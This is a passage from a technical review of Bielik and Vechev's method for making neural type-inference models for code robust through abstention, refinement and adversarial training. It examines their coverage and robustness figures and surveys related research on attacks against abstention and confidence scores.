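Each model needs its predecessor's labels, so the models can't train in parallel. Each one requires an ordinary training run and one or more rounds of adversarial training, and the flow program must be solved for each round. According to Bielik and Vechev's instructions for their code, the full sequence takes several hours, while an ordinary LSTM takes about two minutes on a single graphics card. The networks were small, with states of 128 numbers. For a model thousands of times larger, repeating the training eight times would be very expensive.

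Bielik and Vechev argue that the individual models are easier and faster to train because none has to learn all the predictions. But the amount of data doesn't fall much. After the first model, 80% to 83% of the samples remain, and the last models still train on over 70% of them. Total training time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. When a programmer uses the models, they also have to run one after another, because each needs the previous model's annotations.

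Bielik and Vechev point out that annotation is useful only if one program contains several samples. It works well for type inference, where each program has about 160 samples that often determine one another. A model that decides whether a function contains a security flaw makes only one prediction per function, so once the function has a label, it has left the training set and there is nothing to annotate. A sequence could still give each model its own refinement and a second chance at difficult samples, but later models would learn nothing from the earlier answers.

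### Checking every renaming

When refinement leaves only a few names that a programmer could change, a computer can try every renaming. With $k$ such names and a vocabulary of $V$ words, this takes $V^k$ runs of the network. A finite check is enough, even though there are infinitely many possible names, because all names outside the vocabulary typically become the same input to the network.

A sequence can reduce the number of runs such checks need, although Bielik and Vechev don't work this out. In `v = scale(x)`, where `scale` is a function the programmer wrote, the first model might type the call from the name `scale` alone, and the second might type `v` from its name and the first model's annotation of the call. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, checking every pair of names takes 100 million runs. If 10,000 runs show that the first model gives the right label whatever the function is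 called, the annotation is fixed, and the second model needs only another 10,000. If some names make the first model abstain, the second has to pass the check both with and without the annotation, for a total of 30,000 runs.

The check proves that the model is correct under every renaming of a training sample. For a new program the true label is unknown, so the check proves only that the predicted label doesn't change. A model that wrongly labeled `hex` a number under every renaming would still pass the check.

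Enumeration doesn't work for structural edits, because there is no limit to the code somebody could insert. When too many names remain to try them all, Bielik and Vechev suggest adapting interval bound propagation for renamings and word substitutions. The method replaces each number in the network's input with a range that covers all the permitted words, then computes for each layer a range that is certain to contain the layer's output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted word can change the answer.

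This takes a single pass through the network instead of $V^k$ runs. However, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and one that covers a whole vocabulary is wide from the start. A correct and stable prediction can then fail the test just because the bounds are too loose.

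## How many predictions stay covered

Bielik and Vechev's sequences of models answer about 30% of the samples, and almost all of those answers are right on unedited programs. A programmer also needs to know how many stay right when she edits the code, but the robustness score doesn't show this because it counts an abstention as a success.

### Counting what survives

Once the search for damaging edits has run, every sample belongs to one of three groups. In the group with share $A$, the model gives the correct label on the original program and on every edited version. In the group with share $W$, it gives a wrong label on at least one version, which may be the original. The remaining share $N$ consists of samples on which the model is never wrong but abstains at least once. Then

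$$A+W+N=1,\qquad \text{robustness}=A+N=1-W,\qquad \text{coverage under attack}=A$$

A model that abstains on every sample has $N=1$, so its robustness is 100% and its coverage under attack is zero. For a model that always answers, $N$ is zero and the two measures agree. Comparing the robustness of an abstaining model with that of one that always answers therefore means comparing $A+N$ with $A$.

Suppose the only edit to the colour function is renaming `hex` to `color`. The two constants then give $A=2/12$, the parameter and the call to `substring` give $W=2/12$, and the other eight samples give $N=8/12$. Robustness is 83% and coverage under attack is 17%. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would increase robustness to 100% and leave coverage under attack at 17%.

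Bielik and Vechev's evaluation code marks a sample as "sound" if, under every edit, the model is either correct or abstains. It marks a sample as "sound precise" if the model is correct under every edit and never abstains. The robustness score uses the "sound" count, which allows abstentions.

Both counts depend on how many edits the search tries. Trying more edits can remove samples from group $A$ but never add them, so the measured coverage under attack is an upper limit on the true value.

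### Why a stricter threshold can't improve both

Raising the threshold of a trained network can shrink $A$ but never enlarge it, because a sample that the network labels correctly on every version at a high threshold also passes at a lower one. The same reasoning applies to $W$. Robustness therefore rises or stays level, while coverage under attack falls or stays level.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved a general result of this kind for classifiers with two classes in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. They define the nominal error as the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong or declines to classify, and the adversarial error as the share of perturbed inputs that it gets wrong without declining.

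Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the distributions of the inputs in the two classes, $p_0$ and $p_1$ the frequencies of the classes, and $\tilde f_0$ and $\tilde f_1$ the distributions after an attack. Now enlarge the region where the classifier abstains. Call the added part $B_0$ where the classifier used to answer "class 0", and $B_1$ where it used to answer "class 1". The errors change by

$$\Delta e_{\text{nominal}}=p_0\int_{B_0}f_0\,dx+p_1\int_{B_1}f_1\,dx>0$$

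$$\Delta e_{\text{adversarial}}=-p_1\int_{B_0}\tilde f_1\,dx-p_0\int_{B_1}\tilde f_0\,dx<0$$

When the classifier abstains on more inputs, its nominal error rises by the correct answers it gives up, and its adversarial error falls by the wrong answers it avoids. Both errors move in these directions for any added abstention region and any attack, provided the region contains inputs that the classifier would have answered correctly and attacked inputs that it would have answered wrongly.

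Their worked example has a single number as input. It follows an exponential distribution with rate 1.5 in class 0 and rate 0.5 in class 1, and the classes are equally common. An attack shifts the rates to 1.2 and 0.7, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. A classifier that always answers, with its boundary at about 1.1, has a nominal error of 31% and an adversarial error of 40%. If it abstained on inputs between 0.6 and 1.6, the adversarial error would fall to 24%, but the nominal error, which counts abstentions as errors, would rise to 48%. On unperturbed inputs, it would answer wrongly about 17% of the time and abstain another 30%.

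Al Makdah and colleagues also derive a condition for the best abstain region at a given nominal error. In the example, that region has a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one, except at the two extremes of always answering and always abstaining. They found the same trade-off on handwritten digits, where they trained four classifiers with different limits on how sharply the output may change with the input. The classifier with the loosest limit abstained on less than about a tenth of the input space for thresholds up to 0.95, but on all of it by the time the threshold reached 1. For a classifier like that, a small change in the threshold can change coverage a lot.

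The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since only one of the two errors penalises abstaining. It also assumes that the classifier's decision boundaries stay fixed. Bielik and Vechev train the labels and the abstentions together, which moves the boundaries, and Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether adjusting both at once can improve the trade-off. The argument about thresholds also doesn't carry over to a sequence of models, because a sample that one model declines goes to the next, which may label it correctly. A stricter threshold for one model could therefore raise or lower the coverage of the whole sequence.

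### The test programs

Bielik and Vechev collected the same popular GitHub projects used for DeepTyper. They dropped files shorter than 100 tokens or longer than 3,000, along with TypeScript header files, which contain declarations and little code. They also removed copies and near copies, about 10% of the files. Two files count as near copies if more than 70% of the three-token sequences that occur in either file occur in both. Without this step, a model could do well in testing by remembering a file from training.

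The remaining 3,000 programs are split equally among training, validation and testing. The test programs contain 121,153 samples, or about 121 each, compared with about 224 in a training program. The test has no files above 3,000 tokens, and this limit matters for the results because a longer file gives a model more opportunities to react to an irrelevant edit.

The nine labels are far from equally common. The training log published with Bielik and Vechev's code gives the counts for the training programs.

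| Type | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| any other type (the catch-all) | 138,736 | 62.0% |
| string | 50,015 | 22.3% |
| number | 15,899 | 7.1% |
| boolean | 9,822 | 4.4% |
| function returning void | 4,426 | 2.0% |
| void | 3,857 | 1.7% |
| functions returning a number, string or boolean | 1,157 | 0.5% |

The published command for the conference version's attack specifies 1,000 renamings and 300 structural edits per sample, or about 157 million edited samples over the whole test set. The evaluation takes about 20 minutes for a graph network.

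### Coverage at a target accuracy of 100%

The conference version breaks down the results for the two networks that went through the full scheme, excluding the last model, which always answers. Coverage under attack is the product of the previous two columns.

| Network | Answers | Answers that stay correct under every edit | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT | 29.3% | 90.0% | 26.4% |
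| GGNN | 30.6% | 75.5% | 23.1% |

In a program with 160 samples, the GNT answers about 47 and keeps 42 of them under every edit, while the GGNN answers 49 and keeps 37. The GNT therefore gives a programmer more answers she can rely on while she edits, although its coverage is slightly lower. The GGNN's percentages in the published breakdown add up to 99.5 instead of 100, which could change its coverage under attack by at most about 0.15 points.

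Most of this difference doesn't show in the robustness score, because the score doesn't fall when a correct answer turns into an abstention. In the early version of the paper, the graph transformer answered 24.1% of the samples correctly at this target. For 4.1% of those, at least one edit made it abstain, and no edit made it mislabel any of them.

A GGNN that always answers has much higher coverage under attack than the sequence. After adversarial training alone, 57.9% of its labels are correct under every edit, more than twice the sequence's share. But on the other 42.1%, some edit leads to a wrong label, and the model doesn't flag those samples for the programmer. The sequence gives about 35 percentage points fewer stable, correct answers but avoids nearly all of the unstable ones.

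In the early version, lowering the target from 100% to 99% raised the share of samples the sequence answered from 24.1% to 38.8%, and coverage under attack from 23.1% to 32.2%. Robustness fell only from 99.99% to 99.60%. Most of the added errors were wrong labels on the original programs, not labels that an edit had changed. For a programmer who can accept one wrong type in a hundred answers, the lower target seems clearly better, because it gives her about 40% more answers that survive editing.

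### When every sample gets an answer

With the last model added, the sequence labels every sample and its robustness equals its coverage under attack, which allows a direct comparison with ordinary networks. The baseline figures below are medians of three training runs.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT | ordinary | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| GNT | adversarial | 88.3% | 50.0% |
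| GNT | full scheme | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| GGNN | ordinary | 86.6% | 52.1% |
| GGNN | adversarial | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| GGNN | full scheme | 87.7% | 67.0% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, the full scheme raised the GGNN's robustness by 9.1 percentage points and its accuracy by 1.6. Bielik and Vechev put these gains at 9.2 and 1.9 points in the text of their paper, slightly more than their table supports. The GNT gained 12.3 points of robustness and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The standard deviation of robustness across the three baseline runs was 0.4 to 1.5 points for these networks, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains in robustness. The changes in accuracy are small enough that several runs of the full scheme would be needed to confirm them, and the published command trains it once.

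The output printed beside that command matches the GGNN's figures and shows the counts behind them. The model labelled 22,033 of the 25,120 samples correctly on the original program. It kept the correct label under every edit on 16,819 samples (67.0% of the total) and lost it on 5,214 (20.8%). It mislabelled the remaining 3,087 (12.3%) from the start.

The total of 25,120 is about a fifth of the 121,153 test samples that the same page lists for the LSTM, and Bielik and Vechev don't explain the difference there. The figures should be close to those for the full test set if the smaller set is a random sample of it, but they could be too high if, for example, the selection favoured shorter programs, which have fewer places for a damaging edit.

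The counts also allow a rough estimate of the last model's robustness on its own, if both breakdowns describe similar samples. The GGNN sequence keeps 23.1% of all samples correct without the last model and 67.0% with it, so the last model adds about 44 points. Up to 7.5 of these points may come from samples that an earlier model answers on the original program and declines after an edit. The last model therefore gives a stable, correct label on between 52% and 63% of the 69% of samples that the earlier models decline. The adversarially trained GGNN reached 57.9% on all samples, including the easy ones. The last model may therefore be somewhat more robust than an ordinary network on comparable samples, because the earlier models have filled in some types for it, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

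Bielik's talk shows robustness rising from 45% without special training to 57% with adversarial training and 67% with refinement and abstention. The 45% matches the LSTM in the published results and the 57% and 67% match the GGNN, so part of the rise from 45% to 57% seems to come from a change of network. For the GGNN alone, the figures are 52%, 58% and 67%.

### A label that never changes

These robustness figures need to be compared with a baseline that the paper omits, a program that ignores its input and labels every sample with the catch-all type. No edit can change this program's output, so its robustness equals its accuracy. Both would be about 62% if the test programs have the same mix of types as the training programs.

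That is higher than the robustness of all ten baselines in the conference version, which ranges from 45% to 58%. It is about the same as that of the GNT with the full scheme, and five points below the best result. On unedited code, the networks reach an accuracy of 82% to 89%. Both accuracy and robustness are needed to see that an ordinary network recognises many more types than the trivial program on unedited code, but fewer once someone searches for damaging edits.

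The total also reveals little about the types a programmer would want to know. Named types make up about 38% of the samples. If the GGNN were stable and correct on every catch-all sample, those would account for 62 of its 67 points, and it would be stable and correct on only 13% of the samples with named types. It could instead be stable and correct on all the named types and on less than half of the catch-all samples. The real split is surely somewhere between these extremes, and a count per label would show where.

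### What refinement contributes

Only the early version of the paper tests the parts of the scheme separately, and every test uses a target accuracy of 100% and 230 edits per sample. Coverage under attack is again the product of the two columns before it.

| Network and parts | Answers correctly | Of these, stay correct under every edit | Coverage under attack | Turned wrong by an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
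| LSTM on syntax tree, abstaining | 8.51% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| LSTM on syntax tree, abstaining and adversarial training | 8.67% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Graph transformer, abstaining | 2.51% | 14.44% | 0.36% | 0.09% |
| Graph transformer, abstaining and adversarial training | 2.03% | 28.94% | 0.59% | 0.24% |
| Graph transformer, all three parts | 24.10% | 95.86% | 23.1% | 0.00% |

The four reduced models each have a robustness score above 99.7%, but their coverage under attack never exceeds 0.6%. The LSTM that only learned to abstain covers about 13 of the 121,153 test samples under attack, compared with about 28,000 for the full scheme.

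Adversarial training raised the share of the graph transformer's answers that were robust from 14% to 29%, although the model also answered fewer samples. It did not help the LSTM. Both results fit Bielik and Vechev's explanation that adversarial training helps only when predictions depend on a limited part of the program.

Refinement probably explains only part of the increase from 0.59% to 23.1%. A graph transformer that makes predictions on only 2% of the samples must be abstaining on most constants, which make up about 13% of the types to predict in the training programs and are easy even for an ordinary LSTM. The graph transformer still receives the whole graph, so it doesn't lack information.

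A more likely explanation is the strict target, because one confident mistake in training can rule out thousands of correct answers. Or the model may have started abstaining more as the payoff fell. If either happened, a different payoff schedule or a target of 99% might have given the reduced models far higher coverage on unedited programs. If fewer than a third of their answers still survived the edits, as in these tests, their coverage under attack would have remained below the full scheme's, but by less.

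The full scheme also used five models in sequence. In the early version, one refined model answered 18% of the samples, though at a target of 99%, so refinement seems to account for most of the increase in coverage and the sequence for the rest.

The two versions of the paper together report five of the eight possible combinations of abstention, adversarial training and refinement: none of the three, adversarial training alone, abstention alone, those two together, and all three. Neither version reports refinement alone or with only one of the other two.

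Refinement with adversarial training but without abstention would be the most informative of these. Bielik and Vechev argue that a model must be able to abstain before refinement can remove many edges, because otherwise the hardest samples force it to keep them. If a network with refinement and adversarial training reached 67% robustness while always answering, that argument would be much weaker. A network with refinement and abstention but ordinary training would show how much adversarial training still matters once the graph is small. Their conclusion that the scheme needs all three parts is plausible but only partly tested. The tests show that abstention and adversarial training are not enough without refinement, at least as trained here, but they don't show that refinement needs both.

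### Why the headline figure fell from 84% to 67%

The early version of the paper reports 83.8% robustness for the graph transformer when every sample gets an answer. The conference version reports 62.3% for the graph transformer, and its best result is 67.0%, for the GGNN. The table compares the networks that appear in both versions.

| Network | Training | Early version, 230 edits | Conference version, 1,300 edits |
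|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | ordinary | 54.9% | 47.4% |
| Graph transformer | adversarial | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Graph transformer | full scheme | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| LSTM on syntax tree | ordinary | 4.2% | 45.0% |
| LSTM on syntax tree | adversarial | 5.4% | 51.9% |

The conference version tries more than five times as many edits per sample and includes more kinds of edit. A stronger attack can only lower a given model's robustness, so this could explain why all three figures for the graph transformer fell. The full scheme lost the most, 21.5 points, and a likely reason is that it had been trained against the narrower set of edits. New kinds of structural edit can add nodes and edges that its refinement was not chosen to handle.

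A stronger attack can't explain why the LSTM's robustness rose by about 40 points while its accuracy stayed at 88%. Something else must have changed between the versions, such as how the code applies edits to an LSTM's input, the network's details, or the rule for scoring a sample. The published code doesn't resolve this. Its summary of results lists 45.0% for the LSTM, but its worked example for the same configuration file, with 1,300 edits, ends at 4.19%. Bielik and Vechev describe that example as reproducing the early figure, so they may not have updated it.

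In the early version, the graph transformer was 50 points more robust than the LSTM before any adversarial training, and Bielik and Vechev attributed the gap to each of its predictions depending on fewer positions. In the conference version, the gap is 2.4 points, and after adversarial training the LSTM, which reads the entire program, is 1.9 points more robust. Fewer dependencies may still make a network more robust, and the results for refinement support this, but the comparison between the two kinds of network no longer does.

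The advantage of the full scheme over adversarial training alone also shrank. For the graph transformer, the gain in robustness fell from 29.5 points in the early version to 12.3 points in the conference version. The later figures should replace the earlier ones because the attack was stronger and Bielik and Vechev compared more networks. They reported the ablation only for the earlier set-up, so we can't tell from these papers how the reduced models would do against the stronger attack.

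### Which samples the models cover

A figure such as 26.4% gives every sample the same weight, whether it is a parameter whose type is hard to predict or the number 16. Bielik and Vechev count more positions as samples than the earlier work on DeepTyper did. They add constants and intermediate expressions, so `x + y` yields three samples: `x`, `y` and the sum. They do this to help training, because a model that learns the types of the parts can more easily predict the type of the whole expression. But the added samples also count in the evaluation, and many of them are easy.

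Constants could account for a large part of the coverage under attack. If they are as common in the test programs as in the training programs, about 13%, and the models cover all of them, they make up half of the GNT's 26.4% and more than half of the GGNN's 23.1%. Of the other samples, the GNT would keep about 15% correct under every edit, and the GGNN about 12%. These are the lowest values compatible with the published totals, and the true values are higher if the models abstain on some constants.

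Other samples are almost as easy. A shift such as `v >> 16` gives a number for the types of value that programs normally shift, and a comparison such as `a < b` always gives a boolean. A short list of hand-written rules could label these without any learning, and renaming would not change its predictions. Bielik and Vechev compare their scheme only with other neural networks, so the results don't show how much it can predict beyond what such rules cover. A model that predicted only what the rules cover would have little practical use, however robust it was.

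The running example suggests that the scheme does go further, since the models type the call to `parseInt` and then the variable that stores its result. Rules could do this too if somebody wrote down the return types of all the library functions, whereas a learned model finds them in its training programs. The scheme would be valuable to a programmer if it covered parameters and calls to functions defined in the project, which those rules can't type. For these samples, a name is often the best clue to the type, so they are also where renaming is most likely to change the prediction.

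A prediction of the catch-all label, "some other type", counts as covered, although it tells the programmer only that the type is not one of eight common ones. Neither version of the paper reports which labels the models predict at a target of 100%, or how coverage divides among constants, operators, variables, parameters and calls. The published test data contain the true type and syntactic position of every sample, so anyone who runs the trained models could produce both counts.

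### Other tasks

All the results for the full scheme are for type inference. Bielik describes the techniques as general, and his talk includes figures for two other tasks, but only for ordinary and adversarially trained models. An attack cut the F1 score of a code captioning model, which predicts a method's name, from 39.2 to 19.6, and adversarial training raised the score under attack to 27.5. A malware detector that reads machine instructions had 99% accuracy and about 2% robustness, and Bielik lists adversarial training for it as needing too much computation.

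Of these tasks, malware detection seems to have the most to gain, because people who write malware have a reason to edit it until a detector fails. But each program gets a single label, malicious or harmless, so later models in a sequence would have no earlier answers to build on. Refinement might remove little, since evidence of malice can be anywhere in the program, and someone would still have to decide what to do with a program when the detector abstains. Code captioning has so many possible names that a target accuracy of 100% would probably leave very few answers.

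Bielik and Vechev published their code, both datasets and the trained baseline models, so other researchers can repeat the experiments, including on the dataset with about ten times as many files. Repeating them would be most useful if the results included $A$ and $W$ for each kind of sample against the stronger attack, and covered the missing combinations with refinement.

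## Can abstention itself be attacked?

If a model always answers, an edit can cause only one kind of failure, a wrong label. Letting the model abstain allows three kinds of attack. Evasion makes the model give a wrong label to a sample it had labelled correctly or declined. Forced abstention makes it decline a sample it had labelled correctly. The third attack corrupts the certainty score without changing the most probable label, so that correct labels look doubtful and wrong ones look reliable.

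If a threshold turns the score into a decision, corrupting the score can make the model abstain when its label was right or output a wrong label it had held back. Corrupting the score is a separate problem when people use the score itself, for example to sort a list of warnings.

A programmer can trigger all three failures by accident when renaming a variable, and the worst-case search then measures how bad such an accident could be. With a vulnerability detector, however, the code's author may want a flaw to go unnoticed.

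| | Programmer using type hints | Reviewer using a vulnerability detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | sees a wrong type and may write code that relies on it | sees the label "safe" on flawed code and may let it through |
| Forced abstention | loses a hint and works out the type herself | has to read the code, or never sees it if undecided code passes by default |
| Corrupted score | sees a wrong type marked as certain | finds a real warning at the bottom of a sorted list |

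Forced abstention is a nuisance to a programmer, but it leaves her no worse off than she would be without the tool. For a reviewer, the harm depends on what the project does with undecided code. Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes a week, the detector abstains on 50, and reviewers spend 20 minutes reading each of those, or about 17 hours in total. If contributors could force abstention on 300 changes, the reading would take 100 hours, and the reviewers would probably start skimming. If undecided code passes by default, someone hiding a flaw gains as much from forcing an abstention as from evading the detector. Counting an abstention as a success, as the 2020 robustness score does, therefore suits type hints much better than vulnerability detection.

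### What 1,300 random edits can miss

Bielik and Vechev found both evasion and forced abstention in their test. At a target accuracy of 100%, nearly all the correct answers that the edits changed became abstentions. Evasion was much rarer and nearly always occurred on samples the model had originally declined. The edits made the GGNN mislabel 1.46% of the samples it had declined and 0.06% of those it had answered correctly, or about 1% and 0.02% of all samples. The GNT mislabeled only one sample that it had originally declined.

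These figures are lower limits, because the test drew its edits at random, without using gradients or targeting edits that raise or lower the certainty score. Bielik and Vechev chose 1,300 draws per sample, which they considered a rather high number, to come close to the true number of vulnerable samples. Whether it does depends on how rare the damaging edits are. If each draw has probability $p$ of breaking a sample, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss is $(1-p)^n$.

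| Share of draws that break the sample | All 1,300 draws miss | All 300 structural draws miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The table includes the last column because the draws were not identically distributed. Of the draws, 1,000 only renamed things and the other 300 combined renamings with structural edits, and each draw had its own edit rate. If only a structural edit can break a sample, the 1,000 renaming draws cannot break it. The table therefore shows the scale of the problem, but the chance for any particular sample could be quite different.

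Suppose a model fails only when one variable has one particular name out of a vocabulary of 10,000. If a draw renames that variable one time in five, it picks the bad name once in 50,000 draws on average, so the 1,300 draws have a 97% chance of missing it. Trying each name in turn would find the bad name within 10,000 runs.

Stronger searches existed in 2020. In experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, names chosen with gradients did several times more damage than random ones to a model that predicts method names. So the 2020 figures show that edits can defeat abstention in both directions, but not that evasion is as rare as 1% for the GGNN or a single sample for the GNT. But predictions that no changeable name can reach after refinement are safe from renaming, however strong the search is.

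### Aiming at the decision to abstain

Adding gradients to the search would not be enough, because the search also needs the right goal. The table shows three edited versions of one sample, with invented probabilities. The certainty score is one minus the abstain probability, and its threshold is 0.9. All the probability on wrong types is on a single type.

| Version | Correct type | Abstain | Wrong type | Ordinary loss | Abstain loss, payoff 1 | Output |
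|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 4.61 | 0.05 | abstains |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 3.91 | 1.14 | abstains |
| C | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.73 | wrong type |

A search that maximises the ordinary loss picks version A, and one that maximises the abstain loss picks version B. The model abstains on both, so the test would record the sample as robust. Only version C fools the model, and its loss is low by either measure. To find it, the search has to consider only the versions whose score stays above the threshold and pick the one with the most probable wrong label.

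An attacker who wants to force a model to abstain needs a different search, one for the edit that most lowers the score on a sample the model answers correctly. At a payoff of 1, abstaining adds nothing to the loss, so the search that Bielik and Vechev use in training never targets such edits. This may be one reason their models lost 10% and 24% of their correct answers to abstention. Even without gradients, a search could keep the edit that lowered the score most and vary it, instead of drawing each new edit from scratch.

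Refinement needs its own tests because it determines which edge features the model keeps. An evaluator can read the list of kept features and insert code whose edges match them, since only such code can add new names to the model's input. If refinement has deleted the edges from arguments to calls, a random search wastes the attempts it spends adding arguments. To test whether an attacker can force the model to abstain, the evaluator would insert code that breaks a path, for example by placing a ternary between a variable and the operation that uses it.

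In a sequence of models, the early ones deserve the most attention because later models build on their labels. The test therefore has to follow those labels from model to model to find which positions can affect a prediction. A name with no path to `v` in the second model's graph can still change the label of `v` by changing the first model's label for the call. Checking each model's graph separately would miss that name.

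### Attacks on the certainty scores of image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, ran a directed attack of this kind on image classifiers, corrupting the certainty score without changing any predicted label. Their attack computes how the score responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score if the label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times, and if that fails it leaves the image unchanged. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

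They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000. This area is the average error rate among accepted images over all possible thresholds. The table shows the results for a ResNet50, a standard image network, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack had access only to the network's labels and calculated its steps on ten other networks of the same design.

| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Risk-coverage score | Accuracy |
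|---|---|---|
| none | 69.9 | 76.01% |
| 0.0005 | 141.9 | 76.01% |
| 0.005 | 436.9 | 76.01% |
| 0.05 | 456.6 | 76.01% |

The smallest change more than doubled the score, and with full access to the network, a change of 0.005 raised it to 555. A network that is wrong on 24% of images would score about 240 if its certainty were unrelated to whether it was right, and about 582, the worst possible, if it were more certain of every wrong answer than of any right one. With changes of 0.005 or more, the network's certainty therefore ranked its answers worse than chance, and abstaining on the least certain images mostly removed correct answers.

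The smallest perturbation, 0.0005, is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would round it away. An attacker would have to feed the unrounded values directly to the network. A perturbation of 0.005 is slightly more than one level and could survive saving.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output layer for the decision to answer. A version built on the VGG16 network and trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.8% of the test images with an error of 0.67%. When they aimed the attack at the selection layer, with full access to the network and changes of at most 0.005, the error among the accepted images rose to 7.72%. Aiming at the label probabilities raised it to 8.29%. This second attack moved practically every mistake into the accepted group, since the network mislabels 6.46% of all test images and the error would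 be 8.30% if all of those were among the accepted 77.8%.

The attack on the label probabilities also changed the selection score, presumably because the two output layers share most of the network. With an abstain label, the score and the predicted types come from the same set of probabilities, so an attack on one should affect the other at least as easily. Galil and El-Yaniv compared error rates at the same coverage before and after the attack. A user with a fixed threshold would accept some wrong answers and lose some right ones, but their figures don't show the proportions.

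Adversarial training gave limited protection. Using a change of 0.0005, an attacker with full access to the model raised the risk-coverage score of an ordinary EfficientNet, another image network, from 69 to 292, and that of an adversarially trained one from 73 to 145. A change of 0.005 raised the scores to 553 and 570. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training brings no significant gain, which seems too harsh for the smaller change. They suspect it fails because it focuses on images that cross the boundary between labels, whereas their attack keeps each image on its original side.

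Averaging several networks helped more consistently. At 0.0005, a single ResNet50 reached a score of 269 and an average of ten reached 134, though at 0.005 the average of ten also reached 511. This gives little reassurance about a sequence of models like Bielik and Vechev's, where each sample gets its label from the first model that accepts it, so an attacker has to fool only one.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied the same weakness using expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Their ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, had an accuracy of 88.1%, an average confidence of 91.6% and a calibration error of 0.052. An attack that only lowered confidence reduced the average to 46.5% and raised the calibration error to 0.540 without changing accuracy, using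 an average of 74 queries per image. If the model abstained below 0.9 confidence, this attack would probably have turned most of its correct answers into abstentions. Another attack, which lowered confidence in correct labels and raised it in wrong ones, gave a calibration error of 0.606.

Obadinma and colleagues found that lowering a model's confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images with a confidence near 90%, a drop of ten points took 8.5 queries on average and a rise of ten points took 36.5. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since going from 90% to 80% cuts the odds from 9:1 to 4:1, while going from 90% to 99% raises them to 99:1. Near 80%, where the two steps change the odds by more similar factors, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8 queries. The direction still matters for a system with a high threshold, because an attacker needs to lower the score only slightly to force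 an abstention.

Detecting the attacked images beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. One detector, SpectralDefense, identified ordinary attacks on the same network with 98.0% accuracy, but its accuracy was 65.5% on the confidence-lowering attack and 50.5%, about chance, on the confidence-raising one.

### Counting a rejection as an error

If forcing a model to abstain does harm, a measure of robustness should count that harm. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that most earlier work lets a classifier reject any perturbed image without penalty. Their example is a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so a person has to take over. They suggest that the penalty for rejecting an image should be largest when the image has hardly changed, and shrink as the change grows.

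They fix the largest perturbation $\epsilon$ and a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then count an image as an error with probability

$$R(\alpha)=\Pr\Big[\exists\,x'\in N(x,\alpha\epsilon):f(x')=\bot\ \ \text{or}\ \ \exists\,x''\in N(x,\epsilon):f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\Big]$$

Here $N(x,r)$ contains all images within distance $r$ of the original $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\bot$ means that the classifier rejects the image. Wrong labels count toward $R$ anywhere within $\epsilon$, but rejections count only within $\alpha\epsilon$. At $\alpha=0$, only a rejection of the unperturbed image counts. At $\alpha=1$, every rejection within $\epsilon$ counts, and $1-R$ corresponds to coverage under attack for code.

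The 2020 results for code contain only the two ends of this curve, the coverage (close to $1-R$ at $\alpha=0$) and the coverage under attack. The points in between would show whether a single renaming is enough to make the model abstain or whether it takes twenty edits at once, which matters to a programmer who usually makes one change at a time.

Chen and colleagues use separate attacks for the two kinds of failure. The inner attack searches the small neighbourhood for an image that the classifier rejects. The outer attack searches the large neighbourhood for an image that the classifier mislabels without rejecting. They apply both to their own defence, which rejects an image if a few small steps along the gradient lead to a different label.

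Measured robustness depended on the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0$, the defended classifier's robustness was 60.7% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that does not account for the rejection rule. It fell to 57.4% under an attack designed to make the classifier both mislabel an input and accept it. On pictures of house numbers, the figures were 64.2% and 56.7%. On handwritten digits at $\alpha=1$, three inner attacks on the same classifier gave robustness of 65.8%, 50.9% and 12.3%, so using only the weakest would have overstated robustness about fivefold. Chen and colleagues therefore count an image as broken if any attack in their collection succeeds.

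A defence can look more robust than it is if its rejections aren't counted as errors. On handwritten digits, an earlier defence called CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training) rejected only 1.82% of unperturbed images, and 75.50% of images avoided wrong labels under perturbations of up to 0.4. But for 99.30% of the test images, a perturbation of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject. On CIFAR-10, its loss under attack was 0.72 when rejecting perturbed images didn't count as an error. The loss rose to 1.00, the maximum, when rejecting images perturbed by up to 5% of the allowed amount did count. Chen and colleagues' defence had a loss of 0.43 under both rules, so a classifier can reject suspicious inputs without rejecting almost everything that has changed slightly.

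### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) argues that detecting adversarial examples, so that a model can abstain on them, is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. He shows that a classifier that can reject perturbed inputs up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be used to build one that never abstains and is equally robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

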